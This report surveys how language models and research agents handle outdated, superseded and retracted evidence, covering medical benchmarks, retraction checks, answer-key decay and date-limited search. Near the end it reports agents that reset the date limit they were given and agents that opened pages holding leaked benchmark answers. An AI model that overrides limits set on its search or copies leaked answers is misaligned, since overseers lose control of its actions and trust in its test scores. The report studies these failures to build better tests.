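The researchers tested whether it could find trials that an existing review had missed. They used pairs of successive Cochrane reviews whose conclusions had changed, and counted the studies that appeared only in the newer version as correct answers. Each system could propose 30 trials.

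| System | Reviews with at least one right answer | Average share of the new trials found |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEvidence | 90% | 44% |
| Biomni | 50% | 30% |
| ToolUniverse | 15% | 5% |
| Language models with PubMed search | 10% | 3% |

DeepEvidence, Biomni and ToolUniverse all ran on GPT-5, so the differences between them come from how they searched. Newer models may do better. One new trial is enough to suggest that a review needs attention, but calculating a new estimate requires finding more than 44 percent of the new trials.

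The test was also easier than real monitoring. The systems received the objectives and selection criteria of the updated review, which would not yet exist when an agent is checking whether a review needs updating. DeepEvidence also searched related systematic reviews, so it could have found the updated review and copied its list of trials unless something prevented this.

More importantly, the test included only reviews whose conclusions had changed, so it doesn't measure how often a system would raise a false alarm. A system that always proposes 30 trials will propose 30 even for a review that is still current. Because so few Cochrane updates change a conclusion, false alarms could easily outnumber correct warnings.

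DeepEvidence also didn't have to judge whether the new trials changed the conclusion. If an agent finds the decisive trial 90 percent of the time and recognizes its importance in 80 percent of those cases, it detects 72 percent of changed conclusions. Recognizing the change may be the harder step. Language models did badly at a similar task in Deng and Sinchaisri's study of assistants' memory.

### Looking up a retraction

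An agent can check each article it cites against a database of retracted articles kept by the website Retraction Watch. Anyone can download the database from Crossref, an organization that registers identifiers for articles.

*Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues, 2025) found that a retraction notice sometimes has a different identifier from the article, and that databases spell the same title in different ways. An agent checking for retractions should therefore search by both identifier and title.

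An agent should also read the notice, because the list includes articles that journals have not retracted. Thelwall and colleagues examined 219 prominent articles drawn from the Retraction Watch database and Scopus, a citation database. Journals had retracted or withdrawn 153 outright and retracted and replaced another 26. Sixteen had an official expression of concern, 12 had corrections, and 11 had drawn criticism only elsewhere. One journal had reinstated an article after retracting it.

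The reason for a retraction affects what an agent should do with the claim. Fabricated data or a serious mistake removes the article's support for the finding. If a journal retracted the article because it duplicated an earlier publication, the finding may still be sound, and the agent can cite the original version. In either case, the agent should stop using the retracted article as evidence and check what other support the claim has. A meta-analysis that included the article may need its estimate recalculated.

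### What language models know about retractions

A language model's memory is a poor substitute for looking up whether an article has been retracted. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, April 2026) reports a test of three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run offline. The models read the titles and abstracts of 161 articles that journals had retracted before October 2023, months before the models' training data ended. All the articles had attracted wide attention online, so there was a good chance that the training data included news of the retractions.

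| Model | Retracted articles recognized |
|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B | 29 of 161 (18%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25 of 161 (16%) |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 19 of 161 (12%) |

Combining the models would not have helped much, because they tended to recognize the same articles. Between them, the models recognized 36 of the 161 articles (22 percent). When a model recognized a retraction, its explanation was usually wrong.

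Thelwall also tested 34,070 articles that journals had not retracted. Given their titles and abstracts, the models together wrongly identified articles as retracted only 28 times. But a model's failure to flag an article is weak evidence that it has not been retracted. If an article has a 10 percent chance of having been retracted, and a model that recognizes 18 percent of retractions does not flag it, the chance only falls to about 8 percent.

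The models also couldn't identify from the text which articles deserved retraction. When Thelwall asked them to look for clear errors in the methods, they reported errors in most of the unretracted articles, and Gemma did so in nearly all of them.

Models may also fail to mention a retraction unless someone asks. In the 2025 study, Thelwall and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate the quality of 217 retracted or questioned articles 30 times each. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, even though most of the retractions came before the model's training data ended. The researchers also asked about 61 claims from retracted articles, and the model gave a positive answer about two thirds of the time.

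An author's reputation for misconduct can also lead models to flag papers that haven't been retracted. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a test in which 21 chatbots checked a list of 132 publications for retractions. The list included 50 retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, who has unusually many retractions, and 50 of his papers that had not been retracted. On average, the chatbots recognized fewer than half of the retracted papers. They wrongly flagged almost 18 percent of Boldt's other papers, but only about 4.5 percent of papers by other authors named J. Boldt, which suggests they relied partly on what they had learned about him.

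### Tools that can search

A search tool should solve the problem, but only if the system uses it to check for retractions. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026) tested nine free AI tools on 15 retracted articles between June and September 2025. The researchers asked each tool for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the retracted article, then asked whether the journal had retracted it and why.

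ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for eight of the 15 articles. Claude did so for seven. Three tools made for research, SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, did not answer all five correctly for any article. The tools also included retracted articles in overviews and lists without a warning, from two of 15 cases for Microsoft Copilot to eight for SciSpace. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that some research tools rely on databases that they rarely update. The scoring was strict, since a tool got no credit for calling an article "controversial" without saying that it was retracted.

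In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) took conclusions from 93 retracted stem cell papers and asked chatbots which study had reached each one. ChatGPT-4o based its answer on a retracted article 74 times and mentioned the retraction in nearly two thirds of those answers. Grok 3 relied on a retracted article 69 times and mentioned the retraction in just under half of those answers. DeepSeek almost never found the right article and made up a reference in 82 of its 93 answers.

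Agents that search extensively can also miss a retraction notice. Tay, in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works?*, informally tested academic search tools and the "deep research" modes of several chatbots, and found they could retrieve and summarize a retracted paper. Tay also points to PDFs that users upload. A copy saved before the retraction contains no notice, so an agent should check the retraction status of uploaded articles as well as those it finds.

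None of these tests measures how well an agent does when it is told to check every article against a retraction database. That check takes few resources and needs no judgment from the model, so developers should build it into the system instead of relying on the model to do it.

### Why superseded claims have no register

A retraction is easy to record because it is a journal's decision about one article on a particular date. Nobody has the authority to declare a claim superseded, and claims don't have identifiers. The journal that published the older paper usually has no reason to add a notice, because the paper may have reported its results correctly.

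*From Papers to Progress* (Cusati and Brown, 2026) describes the same problem in software engineering. Later papers refine, contradict or replace earlier claims, but the original papers stay unchanged. The later papers are linked to those claims only by phrases such as "in contrast to", which readers have to find and interpret. Cusati and Brown propose that researchers also publish their claims in a structured form that software can search and link. The proposal is untested. They draw on a survey of 280 researchers, but it mostly shows how experienced the respondents are.

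Even listing the claims would be hard. The 24 reviews that Ahmadzai and colleagues monitored each contained 7 to 86 conclusions, with a median of 23. Some summaries stated no clear conclusion, so the researchers had to search the full text for one. A new trial might overturn one of these conclusions, narrow another and leave the rest unchanged. Experts would also disagree about many entries, as the clinical experts and guideline specialists did over the Spanish recommendations.

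Some kinds of documents have partial registers of replaced or withdrawn versions. Cochrane links successive versions of a review, and NICE posts notices on guidelines it has withdrawn. An agent should check these first, but for most claims it has to find the successor itself and explain how it relates to the original claim.

### Writing a useful flag

When an agent finds a successor, it should tell the reader which claim is affected, the claim's evidence date, what the successor is, how the claim has changed and how confident the agent is. Here is a good flag for an invented review:

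> The 2021 review estimated that the drug cuts deaths by 30 percent, based on trials found up to March 2020. A meta-analysis that searched for trials up to January 2026 adds one with 9,000 patients and estimates a 10 percent reduction (95% interval 3 to 17 percent). The drug still appears to save lives, but fewer than the review estimated. Confidence is high because both analyses cover the same drug, dose and type of patient.

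A poor flag for the same review might be:

> Caution: this 2021 review may be outdated. More recent research is available.

The poor flag could lead a reader to conclude that the drug doesn't work. It gives the publication date instead of the evidence date and doesn't name a newer study for the reader to check. The same warning would apply to almost any review from 2021, including those whose conclusions still hold.

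The description of the change should be specific enough to act on, because the right response differs for "reversed", "smaller effect", "applies to fewer patients", "replaced by a better treatment" and "source retracted". A doctor might keep prescribing a drug whose benefit turned out to be smaller than first reported, but not one that a trial has shown to be harmful.

An agent should choose words such as "possibly" and "probably" to match how often it turns out to be right. In the 2014 study by Shekelle and colleagues, 11 of the 27 conclusions rated "possibly out of date" (about 40 percent) had changed, as had all 15 with a stronger rating. An agent needs a similar record of how often its own flags were right before it can attach percentages to them. Until then, it can explain its confidence by stating how closely the new study matches the old question and whether other studies agree.

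If the agent finds no successor, it should say where it looked and when, for example "no later trial found in PubMed or ClinicalTrials.gov as of 5 December 2026". A flag that names a successor also needs the search date, because the successor may itself have been superseded by the time someone reads the flag.

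## What language models do with outdated and revised evidence

An agent can find the revision of an old claim and still give the wrong answer. Its language model may use the old claim from memory, repeat it from another document in the search results, or leave out part of the revision. Researchers have tested each of these failures separately, mostly on medical questions.

### Cochrane reviews that changed their verdict

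Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, turned 16,501 abstracts of Cochrane reviews into questions, each with a verdict of supported, refuted or not enough information. They had more than one version of the review for 1,535 questions, and the 512 whose verdict had changed form a dataset called MedChangeQA. One question is whether people with sickle cell disease should routinely take drugs to prevent malaria where it is common. The 2006 review found very little evidence either way, while the 2019 version found that the drugs help.

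A third of these questions changed verdict, but only 3 or 4 percent of Cochrane updates changed a conclusion in the studies by Bastian and Bashir. Part of the difference is that the questions had 2.85 versions on average, so many had more than one chance to change, but that still works out to roughly a 20 percent chance of a new verdict at each update. The most common change was from "not enough information" to another verdict, which a review's authors might not call a changed conclusion. Vladika and colleagues also collected the reviews from PubMed, which lacks some Cochrane updates, perhaps mostly those that changed little.

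Eight models gave verdicts from memory, and their answers were graded against both the old verdicts and the latest ones. The table shows F1 as a percentage.

| Model | Released | F1 on old verdicts | F1 on latest verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMC-LLaMA 13B | August 2023 | 35.9 | 33.1 |
| BioMistral 7B | February 2024 | 36.3 | 35.3 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 34.1 | 31.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | September 2024 | 30.8 | 26.0 |
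| OLMo 2 13B | November 2024 | 29.3 | 33.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 26.7 | 34.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 33.9 | 32.2 |
| Mistral 24B | January 2025 | 33.9 | 33.7 |

Six of the eight models matched the old verdicts better than the latest ones, and Vladika and colleagues conclude that all eight rely on outdated knowledge. But the models matched the old verdicts 32 to 41 percent of the time, and random guesses would match either set about a third of the time, so the models mostly did no better than guessing. The scores show that the models knew little about these questions, and are only weak evidence that they remembered the old answers.

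The models' explanations are better evidence. Vladika and colleagues read them and found that outdated references were the most common reason for a wrong verdict. Mistral, for example, cited a 2014 Cochrane review to support giving probiotics to very premature babies, although the 2023 version called for further large trials.

Adding the abstract of the first PubMed result to the question raised five models' F1 scores by 3 to 16 points, but the best was still only 42. All eight models are almost two years old or older, so current models may well have memorized more of the latest verdicts.

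### Weaker knowledge of newer guidance

In the full set of 16,501 questions, average scores were lower for every year after 2016 than for any earlier year. The models' training data ended in 2023, so the cut-off can't explain most of the decline. A better explanation is that older reviews have had more time to spread across the web. Vladika and colleagues searched the public training data of OLMo 2 and found that titles of older reviews appeared more often than those of newer ones.

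*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar decline with clinical guidelines. Its test, TempoMed-Bench, has 721 multiple-choice questions about recommendations that changed between two versions of a guideline. Each question names the guideline and its year. One option matches the current version, one matches an older version, two match neither, and the last is "I do not know".

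| Model | Released | Chose current advice | Chose old advice | "I do not know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 45% | 8% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 55% | 25% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 71% | 17% | 0% |
| MedGemma 4B | May 2025 | 60% | 25% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 71% | 15% | 3% |

Nine other models, released between September 2024 and early 2026, chose the current advice 46 to 60 percent of the time. GPT-4o scored low mostly because it often chose neither the current nor the old advice. When it did choose one, it picked the current advice 86 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for GPT-5.

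Accuracy fell gradually as guidelines got newer, with no sharp drop at a model's training cutoff. An agent therefore can't assume its model is accurate about everything published before the cutoff.

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, tested 12 models released between May 2024 and early 2026 on long-settled and recent medical reversals. All 12 did nearly perfectly on the settled reversals, but Claude Opus 4.5 was right on only 87 percent of the recent ones and GPT-4o on 76 percent. The recent questions may also have been harder. Newer models will probably know more about the guidelines in these tests, but they could still do worse on recent reversals, because the newest guidance will always have had the least time to spread.

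### Questions about past guidance

Models did much worse when asked what a guideline used to recommend. In one TempoMed-Bench question, Guan and colleagues changed only the year, which changed the correct answer. The question describes a Korean woman with a body mass index of 24.2 and a large waist. Under the 2024 Korean obesity guideline, her waist measurement helps establish that she is obese. Under the 2022 version, she is not obese because her body mass index is below 25.

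Models were only 25 to 54 percent as accurate on these historical questions as on current ones. This would be a serious problem for the lawyer who needs to know what doctors accepted before the PEXIVAS results.

The answer options may have exaggerated the drop. A language model wrote them, and in one published example about radiotherapy checklists, the current advice is the longest and most detailed. A model that picks the most thorough-looking answer would do well on current questions and badly on historical ones without knowing either guideline. MedGemma 4B, a small model, scored 60 percent on questions meant to be hard, which also suggests that the options contained clues.

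Guan and colleagues also asked five models whether they agreed with an old and a new recommendation in each year from 2000 to 2026. Ideally, a model would switch from the old recommendation to the new one when the guideline changed. GPT-5 did this in about 4 percent of cases, apparently two of 55, and its answers followed no coherent pattern in 78 percent. The test is very strict because each case requires 54 answers. A model that got each answer right 95 percent of the time, and made its errors at random, would get all 54 right in only 6 percent of cases.

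A date in the question can help a model recall newer information. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) reports that in 4 to 10 percent of cases, four small open models preferred an older fact even though they could produce the newer one when given a time cue. An agent should therefore include the as-of date when it queries its model, even if the user left it out.

### What agentic search added

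Guan and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 access to biomedical search tools, using two systems called ToolUniverse and Biomni.

| System | Current guidance | Historical guidance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 alone | 78.1% | 27.4% |
| GPT-4.1 with ToolUniverse | 76.9% | 30.9% |
| GPT-4.1 with Biomni | 79.2% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 alone | 79.7% | 37.7% |
| GPT-5 with ToolUniverse | 85.3% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5 with Biomni | 76.6% | 43.6% |

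The scores without search are higher than in the earlier table, apparently because these leave out unusable answers and "I do not know".

Search made little difference to GPT-4.1, and GPT-5's drop with Biomni on current guidance is small enough to be due to chance. GPT-5 clearly improved with ToolUniverse, especially on historical questions, but still got nearly half of those wrong. Both models date from 2025, and a newer one may search better.

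In one failed case, the agent found the right Spanish guideline on a digestive-tract tumor but answered incorrectly. Guan and colleagues attribute the error to conflicting information from other pages. But the agent may never have read the recommendation it needed. It was searching for advice on follow-up after treatment, and the PubMed record it opened contains only the guideline's abstract, which has no such advice. An agent should open the full text of a guideline before answering a question about a specific recommendation.

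### Old and new passages side by side

Language models that rank search results tend to favor results with newer dates, but models that write answers often use an outdated passage even when a current one is available. *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 96,124 questions about facts that changed on Wikipedia between June and November 2024, using a search index that held both the old and new versions of each article.

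When the search ignored dates, the top five results included a current version for 87 percent of questions and an outdated one for 88 percent. A decay score reduced the share with an outdated version to 50 percent, but it also reduced the share with a current version to 70 percent.

The researchers then controlled which passages the models received. In the comparison below, each model received seven passages, one of which contained the current answer. The other six were either all irrelevant or included one outdated passage and five irrelevant ones. The models could also answer that they were unsure, so the correct and wrong answers do not add up to 100 percent.

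| Model | Correct, no outdated passage | Correct, one outdated passage | Wrong, no outdated passage | Wrong, one outdated passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93% | 80% | 5% | 16% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87% | 70% | 6% | 21% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75% | 54% | 5% | 21% |

Replacing one irrelevant passage with an outdated one cut accuracy by 13 to 21 points. Increasing the number of irrelevant passages from two to six lowered Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy by less than half a point. The prompt included today's date, the date each page last changed, and an instruction to prefer the latest information.

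The order of the passages also affected accuracy, but the better order differed between models. Given one current and one outdated passage, Llama 3.1 70B was right 90 percent of the time when the newer passage came first and 75 percent when it came last. Qwen 2.5 7B was right 42 percent of the time with the newer passage first and 70 percent with it last. Developers who sort passages by date should therefore test both orders with their own model.

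The outdated passages in HoH were earlier versions of the same article, often almost identical to the current one. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that outdated information on the web is more varied. An old trial and its successor usually differ in more than one number, so they may be easier to tell apart.

### When the only document is outdated

An agent may also retrieve the old advice without its replacement. Ahmed and colleagues tested this with 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and online platform policies. They counted a failure only when a model answered correctly without a document and incorrectly after reading an outdated one.

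In a test with a neutral prompt, one outdated document overturned 37 percent of the correct answers from a Qwen 2.5 model and 30 percent from a Llama 3.1 model. When the prompt instructed the models to follow the document if it conflicted with what they had learned in training, the figures rose to 75 and 66 percent. These results come from only about 50 questions per model, but the effect of the instruction is large. Developers often instruct models to answer only from retrieved documents to keep them from making things up, but this can also stop a model from using correct information from its training when the documents are out of date.

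GPT-5.5, released in 2026, answered 83 medical questions correctly, but after reading one outdated document it no longer answered 74 of them correctly. If the researchers told it to follow the document, the result partly measures how well it follows instructions. Even so, it shows that a fairly recent model can know the right answer and still follow an outdated source.

Ahmed and colleagues also tested what information helps a model reject old advice. For 50 reversals, they kept the document the same and changed the date for which the answer had to be correct, so that the old advice was right for one date and wrong for the other. Dates alone made little difference to the answers. When the prompt also stated when the advice had stopped applying, Qwen 2.5 72B switched correctly in all 50 cases. Llama 3.1 70B did so in 47 when this information appeared in a sentence and in all 50 when it appeared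 in a table. Smaller models improved less.

When an agent finds that newer advice has replaced an older source's, it should record when the old advice stopped applying next to any passage it keeps from that source, for example "replaced in May 2024". If the passage has only a publication date, the model has to work out whether the advice still applies.

### Misleading page dates and newer models

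In *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*, Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence that newer models have made some of these results out of date. They gave models two versions of a Wikipedia page, such as an older one listing a hockey player's former team and a newer one listing the current team. Each version carried the date of its last edit and a collection date, which is when a system downloaded it. The collection date doesn't show which version is current, because a system can download an old copy today.

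The researchers gave one version a collection date that matched the date in the question and the other a collection date one day later, then swapped the dates. Five open models, released between September 2024 and 2026, were 38 to 51 percentage points less accurate when the older version had the matching date. The accuracy of Qwen 2.5 72B fell from 77 to 28 percent. In a follow-up with 128 pages, telling the models to ignore the collection date hardly helped.

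On the same 128 pages, the swap lowered the accuracy of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, both from 2026, by at most 2.3 points. Both models reason before they answer, which may partly explain the small drop. When Qwen3.5-35B reasoned first, its drop in accuracy shrank from 30 to 11 points. But Nemotron 3 Nano, another reasoning model, lost 52 points, so reasoning alone does not prevent large drops.

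HoH's results are probably the most out of date, because the models it tested came out in 2024 and its task also involves choosing between two dated versions of a page. Current frontier models would probably lose much less accuracy from an outdated passage, although agents that run on small open models may still have the problem. Oh and colleagues' results apply less to an agent that finds only the old document, because their models always received both versions.

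### Updating a recommendation

The last failure can occur even when an agent has found the revision and identified it as newer. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) introduces ChronoEvo, a test built from 1,709 changes to clinical guidelines, starting from the same guideline histories as TempoMed-Bench. Each model received an old recommendation and excerpts from the updated guideline, then wrote the new recommendation.

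GPT-5 graded whether each answer recognized the change, was clinically correct, and included every clinically important part of the revision. An answer can meet one of these criteria and fail another. For example, a 2021 Spanish guideline on rectal cancer mostly limited monitoring instead of surgery to clinical trials. The 2025 version says doctors should offer monitoring as an option to patients with no detectable tumor after initial treatment. An answer that says "consider monitoring after initial treatment" recognizes the change but omits the condition that makes monitoring safe, which is that the patient has no detectable tumor.

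| Model | Released | Recognized the change | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2026 | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| Phi-4 | December 2024 | 93.9% | 84.6% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | April 2025 | 94.0% | 83.0% | 63.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | July 2024 | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | April 2025 | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% |

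Two other GPT-5.6 models fully incorporated about 76 percent of the changes. The remaining six models, released between May 2024 and May 2025, fully incorporated 54 to 62 percent.

GPT-5.6 Sol left out or changed something important in 22 percent of its answers, but only 8 percent were clinically incorrect, so at least one answer in eight was correct but incomplete. The test itself may have caused some of these omissions, because Zeng and colleagues asked for concise answers and used GPT-5 to choose the guideline excerpts. If an excerpt lacked a detail that the reference answer included, even a perfect model would have missed it. Longer recommendations were harder to incorporate fully, as one would expect if details were getting lost.

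Larger models did only slightly better. Qwen3-32B has eight times as many parameters as Qwen3-4B and fully incorporated 4.7 percentage points more of the changes. The GPT-5.6 models did much better than any of the open models, so GPT-6 Astra and other newer models may do better still.

### Which changes cause trouble

Zeng and colleagues studied the errors of Qwen3-4B in detail, with its reasoning mode turned off. The model had the most difficulty incorporating replacements, where a guideline drops one recommendation and adopts another. It recognized 94.5 percent of them but fully incorporated only 41.1 percent. It did best on removals, where a guideline withdraws advice without replacing it, and fully incorporated 72 percent. There were only about 75 changes of each kind, and the differences across the 12 kinds could be due to chance.

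The model rarely kept outdated advice, but some changes made this more likely.

| Kind of change | Number of changes | Answers that kept outdated advice |
|---|---|---|
| Strength or certainty of the advice | 149 | 10.7% |
| Advice extended to more patients | 104 | 10.6% |
| Advice restricted to fewer patients | 65 | 9.2% |
| New advice added | 541 | 3.0% |
| All kinds | 1,709 | 5.9% |

A model that copies most of the old wording can easily miss a change from "may" to "should", because the rest of the sentence can stay the same. When the advice is new, there is little old content to keep. The difference remained after adjusting for the length of the recommendations and how similar the old and new ones were.

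When the prompt instructed the model to give the updated evidence priority over the old recommendation, the share of answers that kept outdated advice fell from 5.9 to 4.3 percent, and the share that mixed incompatible old and new advice fell from 4.5 to 2.7 percent. Clinical correctness rose from 80.2 to 82.6 percent. Full incorporation rose only from 58.5 to 59.3 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

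This makes sense, because about 41 percent of the original answers were incomplete and only 6 percent kept outdated advice. Most of the failures were omissions or other mistakes, such as giving the wrong patient group. Telling a model to prefer the new evidence doesn't remind it to include every condition. An agent could avoid some omissions by quoting the new recommendation instead of rewriting the old one, or by checking its draft against the new text for the patient group, the dose and the strength of the recommendation. Zeng and colleagues did not test either method.

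### Models as question-writers and judges

All four benchmarks used language models to write questions or extract the changes, because reading thousands of reviews and guidelines by hand would take too long. The models' errors can look like changes in medical knowledge. GPT-4o-mini assigned the Cochrane verdicts, and two annotators, one of them a physician, found 92 percent of a sample of 100 correct. If each verdict has an independent 8 percent chance of being wrong, about 15 percent of pairs of unchanged reviews could appear to have changed. The annotators were therefore right to check and correct the verdicts for all 512 questions in MedChangeQA.

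In HoH, Llama 3.1 70B wrote the questions, graded the answers and was one of the three models tested. This could have favored it, but people who checked samples of its work found the questions at least 98 percent accurate and the grading almost perfect. The answers were short facts, such as a name or a number, which are easy to grade.

Longer answers are harder to grade, even for people. Ahmed and colleagues had two doctoral students label 200 answers as current, outdated or unclear, and the students agreed on only 76 percent. After a third person settled the disagreements, the automatic judge matched 92.5 percent of the final labels.

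Zeng and colleagues had two surgeons grade 300 of the ChronoEvo answers without seeing GPT-5's grades. The sample overrepresented replacements and some other kinds of change, so its totals don't represent the whole test.

| Judgment | Surgeons | GPT-5 | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognized the change | 92.3% | 91.3% | 99.0% |
| Fully incorporated the change | 52.0% | 57.3% | 85.3% |

The surgeons' stricter grading confirmed the gap between recognizing a change and fully incorporating it, and found it to be wider. The missing details often mattered, since 61 of the 144 answers that the surgeons judged incomplete were clinically incorrect.

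The two surgeons checked the grading more than the benchmark itself. GPT-5 had also extracted the changes from the guidelines and verified them, and the surgeons graded the answers against the recommendations it produced. One surgeon specialized in orthopedics and the other in heart surgery, but the guidelines covered many other fields.

GPT-5's grading may also have favored the GPT-5.6 models, which come from the same company. The gap for Qwen3-4B was nearly the same when GPT-5.6 Sol graded the answers (31.4 points instead of 32.3), but Sol comes from that company too and graded no other model. The advantage of the GPT-5.6 models over the open ones is therefore less certain than the gap within each model's own results.

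## Testing research agents on time-sensitive accuracy

An ordinary benchmark, a fixed list of questions with an answer key, suits research agents badly because the answers go out of date and an agent that can search the web may find the key. A good test of how agents handle old evidence has to set an as-of date for each question, keep the answers current and control what the agent can see.

### Answer keys that expire

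Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, compared the answer keys of five popular benchmarks with what they could find on the web in July 2025. They used a language model to pick out the questions whose answers change over time, then searched for the current answer to each. One key, from 2023, still listed China as the most populous country, so a model that answered India was marked wrong.

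| Benchmark | Released | Time-sensitive answers out of date | All answers out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 37% | 0.8% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 64% | 8.8% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 24% | 2.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 37% | 7.2% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 28% | 3.2% |

The last column comes from a peer reviewer, who pointed out that most questions in these benchmarks are not time-sensitive. Jiang and colleagues replied that the harm is in the questions that are time-sensitive. The reviewer is right that expired answers hardly affect an overall score on TriviaQA. But a test of time-sensitive accuracy contains only time-sensitive questions. If a quarter of its answers have expired, an agent that gives the current answer to every question scores 75 percent at most, and an agent that repeats old facts from memory could score higher.

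Some of these percentages are probably too high. The search for current answers was right only about 90 percent of the time in a sample that people checked. BoolQ consists of yes/no questions, so random guesses would disagree with its answer key only half the time. Its figure of 64 percent suggests an error in the comparison.

The eight models tested, all from 2023 or 2024, were marked wrong for giving a current answer on 8 to 24 percent of the time-sensitive questions. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, on Natural Questions. For that rate to be right, this small model must have known the current answer to nearly every question whose answer key had expired, which is hard to believe. The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini to extract some of the "current" answers from Wikipedia, so they may partly have compared the model with itself.

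Updating an answer key can be cheap. Jiang and colleagues spent about $50 to look up 798 answers. *LiveSearch* (2026) describes a benchmark of financial questions whose wording stays the same while the answers are updated from professional data. This works because databases record a share's current value or a company's latest revenue. A test on research findings needs experts who keep reviewing the evidence, because no database records whether a drug still works.

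### Agents that find the answers

Exam sites, forums and data repositories copy benchmark questions, often with the answers. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Tongyi DeepResearch, an open agent from Alibaba, on six sets of medical questions and checked the pages it opened. The agent opened a page containing the answer for 24 percent of the questions in MedMCQA, an early set of exam questions, and for 1 to 8 percent of the questions in the other five sets.

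The agent was right 98 percent of the time after finding a MedMCQA answer, compared with 90 percent on the questions for which no suspicious site appeared in its results. The researchers estimate that contamination raised scores by up to 4 percent, with the largest effect on a set of hard biology and chemistry questions.

The problem can be much worse with another agent. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened a page with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, another medical set. Tongyi DeepResearch found a leaked answer for fewer than 3 percent of the questions in that set. Developers therefore need to check the search logs of each agent they test. A leaked answer key may also be outdated, in which case the agent gets credit for copying an answer that is no longer correct.

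Replacing questions that models have memorized helps for a while, but the new ones can leak as soon as someone posts them. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026) describes a plan to renew a benchmark every year by removing questions that most leading models can answer without the web and writing new ones from recent information.

### Limiting search to a date

A date-controlled search tool returns only material from before a chosen day. If the tool worked perfectly, a developer could ask an agent what the evidence supported in 2015 and grade the answer against a review from that year.

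Xian, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring temporal effects of agent knowledge by date-controlled tool use*, tested how such limits affect an agent. They collected abstracts of papers that announced scientific breakthroughs between 2000 and 2024, up to about 20 a year, and hid half the words. The agent had to fill the gaps using Google searches with a cutoff date three years before the paper's publication, at publication or three years after it. The score measures how close the completed abstract's meaning is to the original's, with a maximum of 1. The unfilled abstracts scored about 0.66.

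| Model and year of the papers | Search ends 3 years before | Search ends at publication | Search ends 3 years after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, 2003 | 0.764 | 0.689 | 0.677 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, 2015 | 0.659 | 0.779 | 0.774 |
| GPT-4o, 2003 | 0.911 | 0.931 | 0.944 |
| GPT-4o, 2015 | 0.928 | 0.912 | 0.928 |

Later search results helped GPT-3.5 Turbo with the 2015 papers but hurt it with the 2003 papers. With so few papers a year, much of this could be chance. The search cutoff date made little difference for GPT-4o, which scored above 0.9 even when the search ended three years before the paper existed. Its training data probably included many of these abstracts. Limiting search by date doesn't remove what a model learned in training, so a test of whether an agent can find new evidence should use changes that happened after the model's training data ended.

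The agents also tended to reset the date limit, and Xian and colleagues had to add an instruction forbidding this. It is safer to set the limit where the agent can't change it. The engineering benchmark in *OWE-Bench* (2026) enforces the limit outside the agent's own environment, on every request, and never shows it to the agent.

Ordinary search engines enforce date limits badly. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) reports an audit that used questions about events whose outcomes were already known. With Google's date filter on, at least one page revealed major information from after the cutoff date for 71 percent of 393 questions, and the answer itself for 41 percent. DuckDuckGo did worse, with 81 percent and 55 percent of 389 questions.

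The audit also measured how much the leaks helped a model estimate the probability of each event. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. The model scored 0.24 with clean documents and 0.10 with documents that strongly hinted at the answer or revealed it.

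One cause is that a page can keep its original date while its content changes. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) gives the example of a Yahoo Finance page of past share prices, which keeps the same date but always includes the latest prices. The system in that paper uses a language model to filter search results. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) objects that this filter is given the correct answer, so it can remove a genuine early forecast merely because it came true. Its own system filters pages by their current text without giving the filter the answer, and replaces Wikipedia articles with the last version from before the limit.

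Even when a search returns only pages published before the cutoff date, their ranking can reveal what happened later. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) shows that a search for "October 7" limited to the years before 2022 still favors pages about events that resemble the 2023 attack. For research questions, a search engine may rank a trial near the top because it later became famous, which hints at which of two conflicting findings came to be accepted.

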